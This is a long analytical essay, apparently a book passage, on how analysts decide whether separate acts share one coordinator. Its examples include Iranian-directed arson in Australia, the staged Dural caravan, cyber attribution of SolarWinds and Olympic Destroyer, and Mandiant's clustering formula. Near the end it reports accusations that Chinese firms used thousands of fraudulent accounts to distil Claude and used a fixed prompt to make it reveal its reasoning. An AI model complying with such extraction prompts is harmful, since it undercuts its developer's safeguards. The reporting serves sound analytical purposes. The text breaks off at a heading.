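In the ninth of his fourteen hypotheses about how governments misread one another, Jervis proposed that they see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Outsiders see the finished policy but not the bargaining between ministries, the misunderstandings, or the subordinates who ignored instructions. So they look for a rational plan behind the result, even though they know no such plan could explain what their own government does.

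Jervis also draws evidence from outside diplomacy. In labour disputes, management tends to believe, wrongly, that the union's international office directs the local union, and the union tends to make the same mistake about company headquarters and local management. Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united, so at least one party was wrong.

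Outsiders can also mistake one faction's position for that of the whole government. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to act in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority that favoured doing so.

Heuer thought the way analysts work also inclines them to see planning. A scientist can compare many similar cases, but an analyst usually has one and has to arrange fragments of information into a story. The story is more coherent if a government planned what happened than if officials blundered, haggled or followed a routine that didn't suit the circumstances. Evidence of blunders tends to arrive late, in memoirs and released documents. People also expect large effects to have large causes, so many find it hard to accept that a man as insignificant as Lee Harvey Oswald changed history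 by killing President Kennedy. Heuer thought that the preference for coherent stories and the expectation of large causes together explain why conspiracy theories persuade people. He didn't consider most analysts especially prone to such theories, but he presumed that the bias affects their judgements in many small ways.

Jervis's fourteenth hypothesis is that people overlook how well the evidence for their theory may fit another one. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway and expected them to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. Until the two routes parted, the ships' course fitted an invasion equally well, so the likelihood ratio, in the terms used for the warehouse fires, was close to 1. The British and Norwegians took the course as confirmation of a breakout, and the invasion surprised them. Jervis thought their reading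 was too confident, but not foolish.

He described Hitler's demands in the same way. As long as Hitler claimed only areas where Germans lived, his demands were consistent with either unlimited ambitions or a wish only to unite the Germans. The more limited aim could not explain his seizure of the Czech lands in March 1939.

Jervis supported his hypotheses with examples he chose. He didn't count how often governments see too much coordination and how often they see too little, so he could show that the error happens but not how common it is. He also warned against assuming that people who turned out to be wrong had reasoned badly, since Churchill fitted each Nazi move into what he already believed, just as Chamberlain did.

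Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, conceded that it is difficult to show that a particular bias caused a particular misjudgement. He discussed the laboratory findings with experienced analysts on training courses, who broadly agreed that such biases influence their work, and he informally repeated several of the experiments in class. This provides some reassurance, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in real assessments.

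A later experiment further supports the idea that people see more intention than there is. In *It's No Accident* (2008), the psychologist Evelyn Rosset showed people sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and asked whether the act was deliberate or accidental. People who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts to be deliberate. Rosset argued that we assume intention by default and need further thought to reject it. However, her participants judged single acts by individuals. Someone may be quick to assume that an arsonist meant to start a fire without also assuming that a government sent him.

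Analysts can also miss a hidden coordinator because of what they expect. Heuer argued that a deceiver does best by reinforcing what the target already believes, because people fit new information into their existing views. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled a number of German agents and tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. However blatantly he behaved under British direction, the Germans refused to believe he was disloyal, so they missed the British coordinator behind their agents.

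### Two Australian cases

On 20 October 2024 someone set fire to Lewis' Continental Kitchen, a kosher food business in Sydney. New South Wales police said at the time that nothing suggested the attack was targeted. On 6 December arsonists burned the Adass Israel Synagogue in Melbourne. Antisemitic incidents had risen steeply in both cities since the Israel-Hamas war began in October 2023, so two unconnected groups of local extremists would have been a natural explanation.

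At the *Press conference* of 26 August 2025, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence agency, had reached a different conclusion, that the Iranian government had directed both attacks and probably others. ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, said commanders in Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) had worked through a "layer cake of cut-outs". IRGC agents and criminals abroad stood between the commanders and the alleged arsonists, some of whom had acted for money.

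This was a claim about particular acts, which is stronger than a claim that Iran sponsored antisemitic groups. The government has since described some of the evidence. On the evening of the announcement, Albanese said that investigators had traced the funding through the cut-outs to Iran and had identified people involved in Australia and abroad (Prime Minister of Australia, *Television interview*, 2025). In June 2026, Burgess said that two men with strong ties to Australia had organised the attacks from abroad "knowing full well they were being directed by the Iranian regime" (The Nightly, *ASIO reveals Iranian regime arson link to antisemitic bombings*).

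The Australian government named the men and imposed financial sanctions on them in November 2026, as the Minister for Foreign Affairs announced in *Further action against Iran’s IRGC attacks in Australia*. AAP's *Alleged masterminds of anti-Semitic attacks revealed* (2026) describes the allegations against them. Zohair Hassib, an Australian citizen living in Iran, allegedly organised the attack in Sydney. ASIO describes him as a senior agent of the Qods Force and says it knows the name of his superior. It also says that a covert Qods Force unit called Department 11,000 coordinates operations in the West. Kazem Hamad, a former Australian resident with extensive links to organised crime, allegedly organised the synagogue fire from Iraq, where Iran had recruited him through a network of militias.

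Money that leads back to a state, organisers who knew whom they were working for, and a superior whom ASIO can name are much better evidence than two fires at Jewish premises. But outsiders can't check that evidence, because ASIO has kept most of the intelligence secret, and Iran denies the accusation. The later speeches, sanctions and news reports add detail, but they all rely on ASIO, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

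There is less public evidence that Iran could call the attacks off. According to Burgess, the IRGC protected Hamad and supported his illegal businesses until ASIO exposed Iran's role. His backers then lost their enthusiasm and, after pressure from Australian and local police, "threw him in prison". If that is right, they could protect the organiser or jail him. But Japan Today's *Australia spy chief warns of Iran terror threat* attributes the arrest to pressure from Australian and Iraqi police, who may have mattered more than the Iranians did. Either way, the arrest came more than a year after the fire and doesn't show whether anyone in Iran could have stopped the arsonists once Hamad had hired them.

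ASIO did not attribute the whole series of attacks to Iran. At a press conference with Prime Minister Albanese, Burgess said the Iranian regime was not responsible for every antisemitic act in Australia. He said that in October 2024 the incidents shifted from intimidation to direct attacks on people, businesses and places of worship, and that Iran had started the first of these attacks but had not directed all of them. Later attackers may have been imitators or worked for somebody else. When a television interviewer asked whether the IRGC had carried out most of the serious attacks, Albanese said he didn't think it would be fair to say so.

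Jervis's ninth hypothesis also applies to the supposed coordinator itself. ASIO said that Iran's diplomats in Australia were not involved, and advised Albanese that the ambassador had not known about the attacks. Australia expelled him anyway, which makes sense as a message to the state he represented. But "Iran" includes both an embassy that apparently knew nothing and a covert unit that allegedly gave the orders. The links Burgess described lead to IRGC commanders and don't show who else in Tehran approved, if anyone.

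A few months before the announcement, Australia had dealt with a case that at first looked similar. In January 2025 police learned of a caravan in Dural, on the north-western edge of Sydney, containing explosives and a note listing the addresses of Jewish targets. When the story came out, the premier of New South Wales, Chris Minns, called it terrorism. On 10 March the Australian Federal Police announced that the plot was fake. Someone involved in organised crime had kept his distance and hired local criminals to obtain the caravan, load it with explosives and antisemitic material, and leave it in a chosen place. The plan was then to warn the police of an attack in return for some advantage. The explosives were up to forty years old, and there was no detonator. In February, before the public knew this, the New South Wales parliament had passed tougher laws against hate speech and attacks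 on places of worship.

The people who suspected a coordinator behind the caravan were right, but they were wrong about what he wanted. He succeeded for a time by giving a worried public the kind of plot it already feared, which is the method Heuer recommended to deceivers. Police had also been saying that they suspected foreign actors of paying local criminals to carry out attacks (WYSU, 2025). That suspicion seems to have been correct in the two arson cases.

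### Checking assumptions and comparing explanations

American analysts learn a set of exercises meant to catch such errors. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 US government handbook, includes one called the key assumptions check. The analyst writes down the current judgement, then lists every premise, stated or unstated, that must hold if it is right. The analyst asks why each premise should be true and whether it would stay true if circumstances changed, then keeps only the premises the judgement really depends on and notes what information would undermine them.

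The judgement that terrorists meant to bomb the addresses in the Dural note rested on at least three assumptions: the explosives could go off, whoever assembled them meant to use them, and nobody stood to gain if the police found the caravan. The missing detonator should have weakened confidence in the first two. The third is easy to leave unstated because few people imagine that a plotter might want the police to find the explosives. The federal police later said that experienced investigators had suspected a fabrication almost immediately.

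Analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer devised, takes longer. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, with help from colleagues who see the matter differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including things that ought to have happened and didn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation.
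4. Remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, and reconsider whether the list of explanations is complete.
5. Go through the explanations one at a time and try to reject each of them. The one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour, is the likeliest.
6. Check whether the result depends on a few items that could be mistaken or planted.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not only the preferred one.
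8. Name future events that would show the judgement to be wrong.

A simplified matrix for the Australian cases might look like this:

| Evidence | A foreign state directed it | A criminal arranged it for private gain | Local extremists acted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is Jewish | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| The people on the spot did it for money | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |
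| The organiser used go-betweens | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |
| The money leads back to a state's officers | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| The organiser planned to tip off the police | inconsistent | consistent | inconsistent |

At the fourth step, analysts should disregard the choice of target, although it drew most of the public attention. Payment and go-betweens suggest the organiser wasn't a local extremist, but they don't show whether it was a foreign state or a gangster. For that, an analyst needs to know where the money came from and what the organiser planned to do next. The money trail to Iran, if ASIO is right about it, shows that a foreign state was behind the arson cases, while the planned tip-off shows that a gangster was behind the Dural case.

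The matrix also shows some weaknesses of the method. Someone who hires criminals through go-betweens usually pays them, so an analyst who counts both payment and go-betweens against the extremists is partly counting one fact twice. The word "inconsistent" covers everything from mildly surprising to nearly impossible, while a likelihood ratio would distinguish these degrees. The matrix omits how probable each explanation was before the evidence came in.

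Trials with working analysts have been discouraging. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or work without it on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The analysts who had learned the method didn't follow all its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and some signs that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

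Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami had looked at accuracy more closely in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). Analysts who used the method were better at telling which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the control group's. A purely arithmetical correction worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to one across all the explanations, and then combining the answers of several analysts, reduced the average error by 61 percent.

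Martha Whitesmith tested the method on an intelligence scenario and reported the results in a 2019 article and a 2020 book, *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*. The method didn't reduce confirmation bias or serial position effects, in which people weigh evidence differently depending on when they receive it.

These results are evidence against using the matrix to calculate an answer. They are weaker evidence about the first step, listing the explanations, because experimenters who need a problem with a known answer usually have to decide on the possible explanations in advance. At Dural, the hard part was thinking of a staged plot at all, and anyone who listed it would have known to look for a detonator. It seems reasonable for analysts to keep listing explanations and looking for evidence that distinguishes between them, but to get the final probabilities from several people working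 independently and a little arithmetic.

### Whether Russia, China, Iran and North Korea form an axis

Analysts face the same problem on a larger scale with Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, which Washington regards as its main adversaries. In its Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that cooperation among the four had been growing faster in recent years. It described their ties as primarily bilateral and mostly about security and defence. It judged that Russia's war in Ukraine had accelerated these ties, and expected the trend to continue however the war ended. It also thought that the alignment made a conflict with one of the four more likely to draw in another, and that China was critical to the alignment's global importance.

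That description doesn't require a coordinator. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Richard Fontaine went further in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, calling the four an "axis of upheaval". They argue that the four share a determination to overturn an international order they believe the United States dominates, and that they do more damage together than they could separately. They don't claim that one capital gives orders to the rest.

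There is solid evidence that Iran, North Korea and China cooperate with Russia. Iran has supplied Russia with attack drones and the means to build more, and Russia has offered Iran military and technical support in return, according to the 2025 assessment. North Korea has sent shells, missiles and thousands of soldiers, who fought Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region. Chinese companies sell Russia electronics and machine tools that its arms factories need. Western sanctions hurt each of the four countries less when it can trade with the other three. A planner who studied Russia alone would underestimate how long it can keep fighting.

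Critics of the label point out that these are mostly deals between pairs of governments, with different terms. Russia's June 2024 treaty with North Korea requires each country to help the other if it is attacked, but Russia's January 2025 treaty with Iran contains no such promise. When Israel and then the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, Russia and China condemned the attacks but sent no forces to defend it. An alliance that acted as one body would probably have done more, although the treaties didn't require it.

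Under the ranking of evidence above, the arms and the money count as exchanges between governments that each want something, while hostility to the United States and the experience of sanctions count as a common cause. China comes closest to having power over another member, since Russia depends heavily on Chinese trade. But dependence creates only the potential for control, as the International Court of Justice held about the contras. To show control, an analyst would need a case in which China told Russia to stop doing something important and Russia obeyed against its own wishes.

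Past surprises can also distort this judgement. Heuer suggested in 1981 that Americans who remembered being surprised by the break between China and the Soviet Union were preoccupied with a possible reconciliation because it was so easy to imagine. Today, someone who remembers the break might just as easily expect the partnership between China and Russia to collapse. In both cases, people rely on memory instead of evidence about what the governments currently want.

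Supporters and critics of the word "axis" disagree less about the facts than about what the word leads people to expect. The evidence supports using it to mean that the four countries strengthen one another, but it could also lead an analyst to wrongly treat a North Korean missile test and a Chinese naval exercise in the same week as parts of one plan. Critics, though, can take too much comfort from the lack of a joint command. If a war tied down American forces in the Middle East, China or North Korea might take advantage of it without consulting anyone. American planners would still face two crises at once, and they couldn't end one by putting pressure on the government behind the other.

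## How cyber investigators decide that several attacks have one author

After a break-in on a computer network, investigators seldom have a suspect to question, so they work from what the intruders left behind, such as program files, login times and the internet addresses they connected from. Investigators try to work out whether the same people broke into other networks, and then who those people are.

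### From traces to a named group

Collier and Ronis (2023), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, divide the work of attributing attacks into three tiers. They wrote for Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins and now belongs to Google. In tactical attribution, analysts group traces that seem related, without asking who left them. In operational profiling, they describe what the group can do and what it seems to want, so that defenders can anticipate its next move. In strategic attribution, they identify the people, organisation or sponsor responsible. The later tiers depend on the tactical grouping, so a mistake there affects both.

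Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives an example of how a cluster begins. One bank receives an email with a malicious attachment, and another reports an infection with the identical file, which analysts recognise by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. A blog post connects the same file to a suspected email campaign. These links are enough to start a cluster, but the analysts must write down why they think the links are more than coincidence. Before they attribute the cluster to a single actor, they normally watch the activity for at least six months. They also look for evidence against a single actor, such as a sudden change of methods or targets.

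An identical file is better evidence than a shared method, because unconnected attackers often exploit the same newly discovered flaw. Google's *M-Trends 2026* calls this a "global event" and distinguishes it from a "campaign", in which one or more groups pursue a single objective. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* describes a global event made up of three campaigns by different actors, whose common cause was a flaw in Palo Alto Networks firewalls that they all exploited, like the failed harvest in the port towns.

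Mandiant calls a new cluster "uncategorized" and gives it a number with the prefix UNC. According to Mandiant's *Threat Intelligence*, an e-book for customers, a cluster can start with just two emails that use the same bait and the same malware (malicious software). Analysts merge two clusters when the evidence shows that the same operators were behind both. If they only suspect a link, they note it and keep tracking the clusters separately. The database keeps the original clusters after a merge in case later findings change the analysts' minds.

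Mandiant had identified more than 3,000 such clusters by 2023. It names the ones it understands best, using APT (for "advanced persistent threat") if it believes a state sponsors the group and FIN if it believes the group is criminal. Reaching that point can take years. Mandiant investigated the first incidents of one extortion group in October 2018, tracked it as UNC1878 in 2020 and named it FIN12 in 2021.

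Analysts who follow these rules will make more false splits than false merges. That is reasonable if false merges do more harm. A false merge puts two groups' tools and victims in one profile, and analysts then compare every new incident with that mixed profile. If they keep one group's clusters apart by mistake, they can still merge them later. But Collier and Ronis warn that if analysts demand too much evidence before merging, the people who rely on them will struggle to respond to threats in time.

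### The SolarWinds cluster

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that someone had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks and then contacted an address under a single internet domain. Victims in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East therefore had the same file and the same domain in their records. FireEye could group their cases under the label UNC2452 without knowing who was responsible.

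It was much harder to connect UNC2452 with earlier attacks. The intruders often used separate servers for each victim, gave them names copied from the victim's own machines, and connected mainly from addresses in the victim's country. In at least one case they used a program, TEARDROP, that shared no code with any malware FireEye had seen before. They removed their tools once they could log in with stolen passwords. Such care suggests a capable spy service, but it removes the overlaps that would show which one. The intruders made one mistake, which was to leave the copied names visible in their servers' security certificates. An investigator could therefore search scans of the whole internet for outside machines that used the names of a victim's machines.

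Russia was soon rumoured to be behind the SolarWinds hack. Wetzel (2020), in *SolarWinds Attribution*, warned that attributing the attack before the evidence supported it would bias analysts towards certain actors and behaviours. In April 2021 the American and British governments attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR (*APT29*, in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods). APT29 is Mandiant's name for a group it had tracked since at least 2014 and thought the SVR probably sponsored. In the blog post *US Government's attribution for the SolarWinds hack*, r-dube (2021) pointed out that the White House fact sheet did not disclose the clues behind this conclusion.

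Mandiant still kept UNC2452 separate. *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021) described two more clusters that December. UNC2652 sent malicious emails to diplomatic targets, and UNC3004 reached its victims through the companies that ran their cloud services. Microsoft had already linked both to the SolarWinds intruders under the name Nobelium. Mandiant's analysts found the link plausible but lacked the evidence to conclude it with high confidence. Mandiant merged UNC2652 into APT29 in April 2022 and had merged UNC2452 as well by May, about a year and a half after FireEye's first report.

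Mandiant merged UNC2452 into APT29 on the basis of its own first-hand data and a long comparison of the two, according to Security Solutions Media's *UNC2452 attacks traced back to Russian espionage group* (2022). Its conclusion matched the American government's, but this agreement is weaker support than two independent judgements would be, because Mandiant's analysts had known the government's conclusion for a year. They did not simply adopt it, though, since they kept treating the link as unproven during that year.

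Shared methods alone may not be enough to identify who carried out an attack. Bienstock, Derr and colleagues (2022), in *UNC3524*, described intruders who collected email in bulk. According to the *UNC3524* entry in Malpedia, a public malware library, their techniques partly overlapped with those of two Russian groups, APT28 and APT29. Mandiant merged the cluster into APT29 six months later, but those overlaps alone could not have justified the choice, because the intruders shared techniques with both groups.

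A name can also cover more than one team. Jenkins, Atkins and Black (2023) saw APT29 infect victims in several different ways at the same time, and in *Backchannel Diplomacy* they took this as a sign of distinct operators. If these operators all answer to the SVR, it can presumably order all of them to stop. But a defender who learns to block one team may still be vulnerable to another.

### Mandiant's similarity algorithm

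*Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) describes the algorithm that Mandiant built to find pairs of clusters worth examining. At the time, the company had 50 named groups and thousands of clusters. Three thousand clusters make about 4.5 million pairs, far more than analysts can compare by hand.

For every group or cluster, the program draws up a summary under topics such as malware, infrastructure and methods. Each topic contains terms, for example the names of particular malware families, with a count of how often analysts have recorded each one. The program then weights the terms so that rare ones matter more, using a formula common in document searches:

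score = (uses of the term ÷ uses of all terms in that topic) × ln(all groups ÷ groups that use the term)

The fraction measures how prominent the term is within one group, and the logarithm measures how rare it is across all groups. With 50 groups, a tool that only 2 use has a rarity weight of ln(50/2) = ln(25), about 3.2. A method that 48 use has a weight of ln(50/48), about 0.04, so the tool counts roughly eighty times as much. Something that all 50 groups do has a weight of zero, just as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 can't change the police's view of the fires.

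Each group now has a list of scores for each topic, which the program treats as an arrow, or vector. To compare two groups, it measures how nearly their arrows point the same way, using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are one group's scores, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the other's. Since the scores can't be negative, the result runs from 0, for groups with nothing in common, to 1, for groups with the same terms in the same proportions. The following invented example compares an established group with a new cluster on malware alone:

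| Program | Groups using it | Rarity weight | Share of group's records | Group's score | Share of cluster's records | Cluster's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 2 of 50 | 3.22 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Less rare | 10 of 50 | 1.61 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Common | 48 of 50 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.03 |

The similarity is 0.80, almost entirely because of the rare program. If the cluster had used only the common program, the similarity would be 0.03.

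Because the formula ignores the length of the arrows, a small new cluster can match a group with years of records. Berninger counts this as an advantage, since finding such matches is one of the tool's main uses. But the score measures how similar the recorded evidence is regardless of how much there is, so a cluster with a single record, one sighting of the rare program, would also score 0.80.

The program then has to combine the topics. Mandiant first took a simple average, but its analysts felt that malware and methods should count for more than, say, the location of servers. They couldn't agree on weights free of their own bias, and they had analysed too few real pairs of clusters to learn the weights from those. Two data scientists suggested making artificial clusters by drawing random samples from the records of well-established groups. Two samples from the same group counted as similar,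 and two from different groups as dissimilar. This gave them thousands of labelled pairs, to which they fitted a logistic regression:

combined similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = c + w₁ × (malware similarity) + w₂ × (server similarity) + …

The fitting procedure finds the constant c and the weights w that best separate the two kinds of pair. Suppose the constant is −3 and the weights are 5 for malware and 1 for servers. A pair with similarities of 0.8 in malware and 0.1 in servers would have a combined score of 0.75, while a pair with those values reversed would have a score of 0.15.

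Mandiant began using the program in December 2018, and Berninger reports that it helped to find or justify dozens of merges. He gives no error rates, but he mentions that analysts enter the records by hand and not always consistently, and that the program uses the date when they recorded an activity instead of the date when it happened. Even if only one unrelated pair in a thousand scored highly, 3,000 clusters would produce about 4,500 false leads. Mandiant rightly treats a high score as a reason to investigate.

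### What the artificial clusters cannot teach

The artificial pairs come from groups that analysts had already defined. If the analysts had wrongly merged two sets of intruders under one name, the program would learn that samples from both belong together. The artificial pairs would also be easier to match than real ones, because each random sample from a group's file mixes records from different years and victims, which makes two samples look alike. Two real operations by the same people may share much less, especially if they use new servers for every victim, as the SolarWinds intruders often did.

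The training pairs also have only two labels, same group and different group, so none is marked "different teams that bought from one supplier" or "different teams under one commander". If two gangs rent the same rare malware from a developer who has no say in their targets, the program will give them a high score for malware, but their relation to the developer is at most sponsorship. If one spy service runs two teams and makes each build its own tools, they will get a low score even though one commander can stop both. No choice of weights can fix this, because the labels don't show who supplies or commands whom. Investigators need other evidence for that, such as payments, orders or informants.

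Most groups also lack a distinctive way of working. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) tested whether behaviour could replace traces such as addresses and file hashes, which attackers can easily change. It combined two public collections of group profiles and added exploited flaws and techniques from further reports, but 64 percent of groups still had no behaviour specific to them. Analysts therefore have to rely heavily on rare tools and files, which attackers can buy, share or forge.

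### Solar Sunrise

Between 1 and 26 February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US Department of Defense systems, most of them at air force bases. At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors. According to the National Security Archive (2023), which has published documents from the investigation (code-named Solar Sunrise), officials suspected Iraq because the intruders' path ran through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq, and because they seemed to be choosing military systems methodically. The FBI told all its field offices in a memo, *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns at the Department of Defense. The deputy secretary of defense, John Hamre, called it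 the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

After three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers from Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had guided them. The investigators had been right to treat the intrusions as one series and to think that someone was directing it. But they wrongly inferred a sponsor from the series, partly because people tend to see central direction in others' actions.

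None of the evidence for Iraq was strong. The intruders exploited a known flaw in one version of the Solaris operating system, and anyone looking for machines with that flaw could have found the same bases. Hackers commonly route attacks through several countries to hide their location, and even a slightly cautious Iraqi service would have avoided a nearby internet provider. The timing would have been stronger evidence if attacks on military networks had been rare, but the Pentagon was poor at detecting intrusions, so investigators had little idea how often teenagers were breaking in. They found the culprits by using logs from universities and private computer owners to trace the attacks back from one machine to the next.

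### Winnti and the problem of names

"Winnti" began as the name of a piece of malware found in attacks on online games companies. Security companies then used it for the people behind those attacks, and later for other intruders with the same or similar tools. Collier and Ronis write that the label became "increasingly vacuous" and blame inconsistent methods, dubious clustering and too little cooperation between companies.

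The name given to a suspected attacker can lose its meaning even if each link between incidents looks reasonable. Suppose one company connects incidents A and B because both involved the same malware, and a second connects B and C because both used the same server. If a third company accepts both findings, A and C end up under one name although they have nothing in common. Each new link can bring in another set of incidents. After a few years, it may be unclear whether the name refers to a team, a tool or a country's hackers in general.

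To make its names more orderly, Google Threat Intelligence Group introduced a system in July 2026 that gives each named group a two-word name whose second word shows the group's country or type (*Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*, 2026). APT29 became ICE RELIC, since RELIC stands for Russia. Clusters in early investigation keep their UNC numbers, so an uncertain cluster doesn't get a country until analysts know more.

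A separate set of labels shows how confident analysts are that a cluster is linked to a named group. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* reserves "Mandiant Confirmed" for full confidence. "Mandiant Suspected" means moderate or high confidence, which may rest on several overlaps in good data. "Possible Association" means low confidence, perhaps based on a single overlap or on methods that many attackers use. Customers can choose whether to include the weaker links when they look up a group.

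This preserves the doubt for anyone who looks at the labels, but the new names also make a larger claim than the old ones. "APT" meant that Mandiant believed some state was involved, whereas "RELIC" identifies the state without indicating how sure the analysts are. Google also concedes that its groups rarely match other companies' groups exactly, because each company sees different victims. Two companies can therefore agree about every incident they have both investigated and still mean different things by names that people treat as synonyms.

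### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018 a destructive program disrupted the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Researchers soon found that its code resembled that of several known groups. That month, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that such a mixture could be a sign of a false flag, a deliberate attempt to make an attack look like someone else's work.

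The most striking similarity was in the "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a file and that records which tools built it. The security company Kaspersky compared the header with its collection. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky as saying that it matched known malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group, 100 percent and matched no other file. A weighting like Mandiant's would give this match almost as much weight as any trace could get.

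Kaspersky's researchers then checked the header against the program it was attached to and found that the two did not match, as they explain on Securelist, the company's research site. They concluded that someone had deliberately copied the header from the Lazarus samples. SecurityWeek reported that Kaspersky had also found signs of APT28, the Russian group, and that another company, Intezer, had found links to China. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

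A rare trace is good evidence only if nobody would fake it. Suppose a Lazarus program would carry this header with probability 0.5, and an unrelated program would carry it by accident with probability 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is then 5,000. But if 2 percent of other attackers would copy the header to frame Lazarus, the probability that an unrelated program carries it rises to about 0.02, and the ratio falls to about 25. A forger will prefer the traces that analysts find most convincing, if he can obtain them. Once the researchers knew the header was false, it became evidence that Lazarus was not the author, because Lazarus would have had no obvious reason to forge its own mark.

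### Many accounts, few operators

Similar methods can reveal that a handful of customers are behind thousands of accounts on an online service. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, does not sell access to them in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting around this restriction. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and had trained their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation.

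Anthropic had to show that the accounts belonged together and, separately, who was behind them. It grouped the DeepSeek accounts because they had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. To identify the companies, it used internet addresses and metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. It says it traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own services.

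The shared payment methods are like the arsonists' bank account, but they have the same weakness as an account that belongs to a moneylender. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Two companies that used the same reseller could share accounts and payment methods without any contact with each other. The payments may therefore identify the reseller rather than the company, and the case against a particular company depends on the metadata.

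Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A single decision could explain this, but independent customers also switch to new models. To judge this evidence, an outsider would need to know how fast ordinary heavy users switched, and the post doesn't include that information.

In September 2026 Anthropic described a larger operation. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The exchanges came from over 3,500 accounts, all using the same fixed instruction to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that the accounts were part of a single coordinated effort. The strength of that inference depends on the instruction,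 since strangers are very unlikely to write the same long and unusual text but might all copy a short one from a public forum. Showing that Alibaba was behind the effort requires evidence beyond the shared text.

Accounts controlled by one company may send very different content. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts. The customers were unconnected and presumably asked about many different subjects. An investigator who compared only the questions could have taken the accounts for thousands of independent users, although one company controlled them.

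Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It published totals, the kinds of evidence it had used and one approximate example of a prompt, but not the addresses, payment records or metadata that would let others repeat the attribution. Outsiders could check when MiniMax released its model, but not whether any account belonged to MiniMax. None of the three companies it accused had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with them and used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, but it was also in the best position to know.

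Some support came on 8 September 2026, when the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in an alert, including all three from February. Exame reports that the agencies said these companies had also systematically copied from models made by OpenAI, Google and xAI. If those American companies supplied their own records, the alert is a good second source. But Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so part of the alert may be based on Anthropic's own evidence.

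## The communist bloc and the Sino-Soviet split

Unlike cyber investigators, who often start without knowing who the actors are, American analysts in the early Cold War knew who governed the Soviet Union and China. They had to decide whether the Soviet government directed the Chinese one. For about ten years most senior officials in Washington thought that it did, or at least that the two acted as one. By 1969 Soviet and Chinese soldiers were killing each other on their border.

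### Why one bloc looked likely

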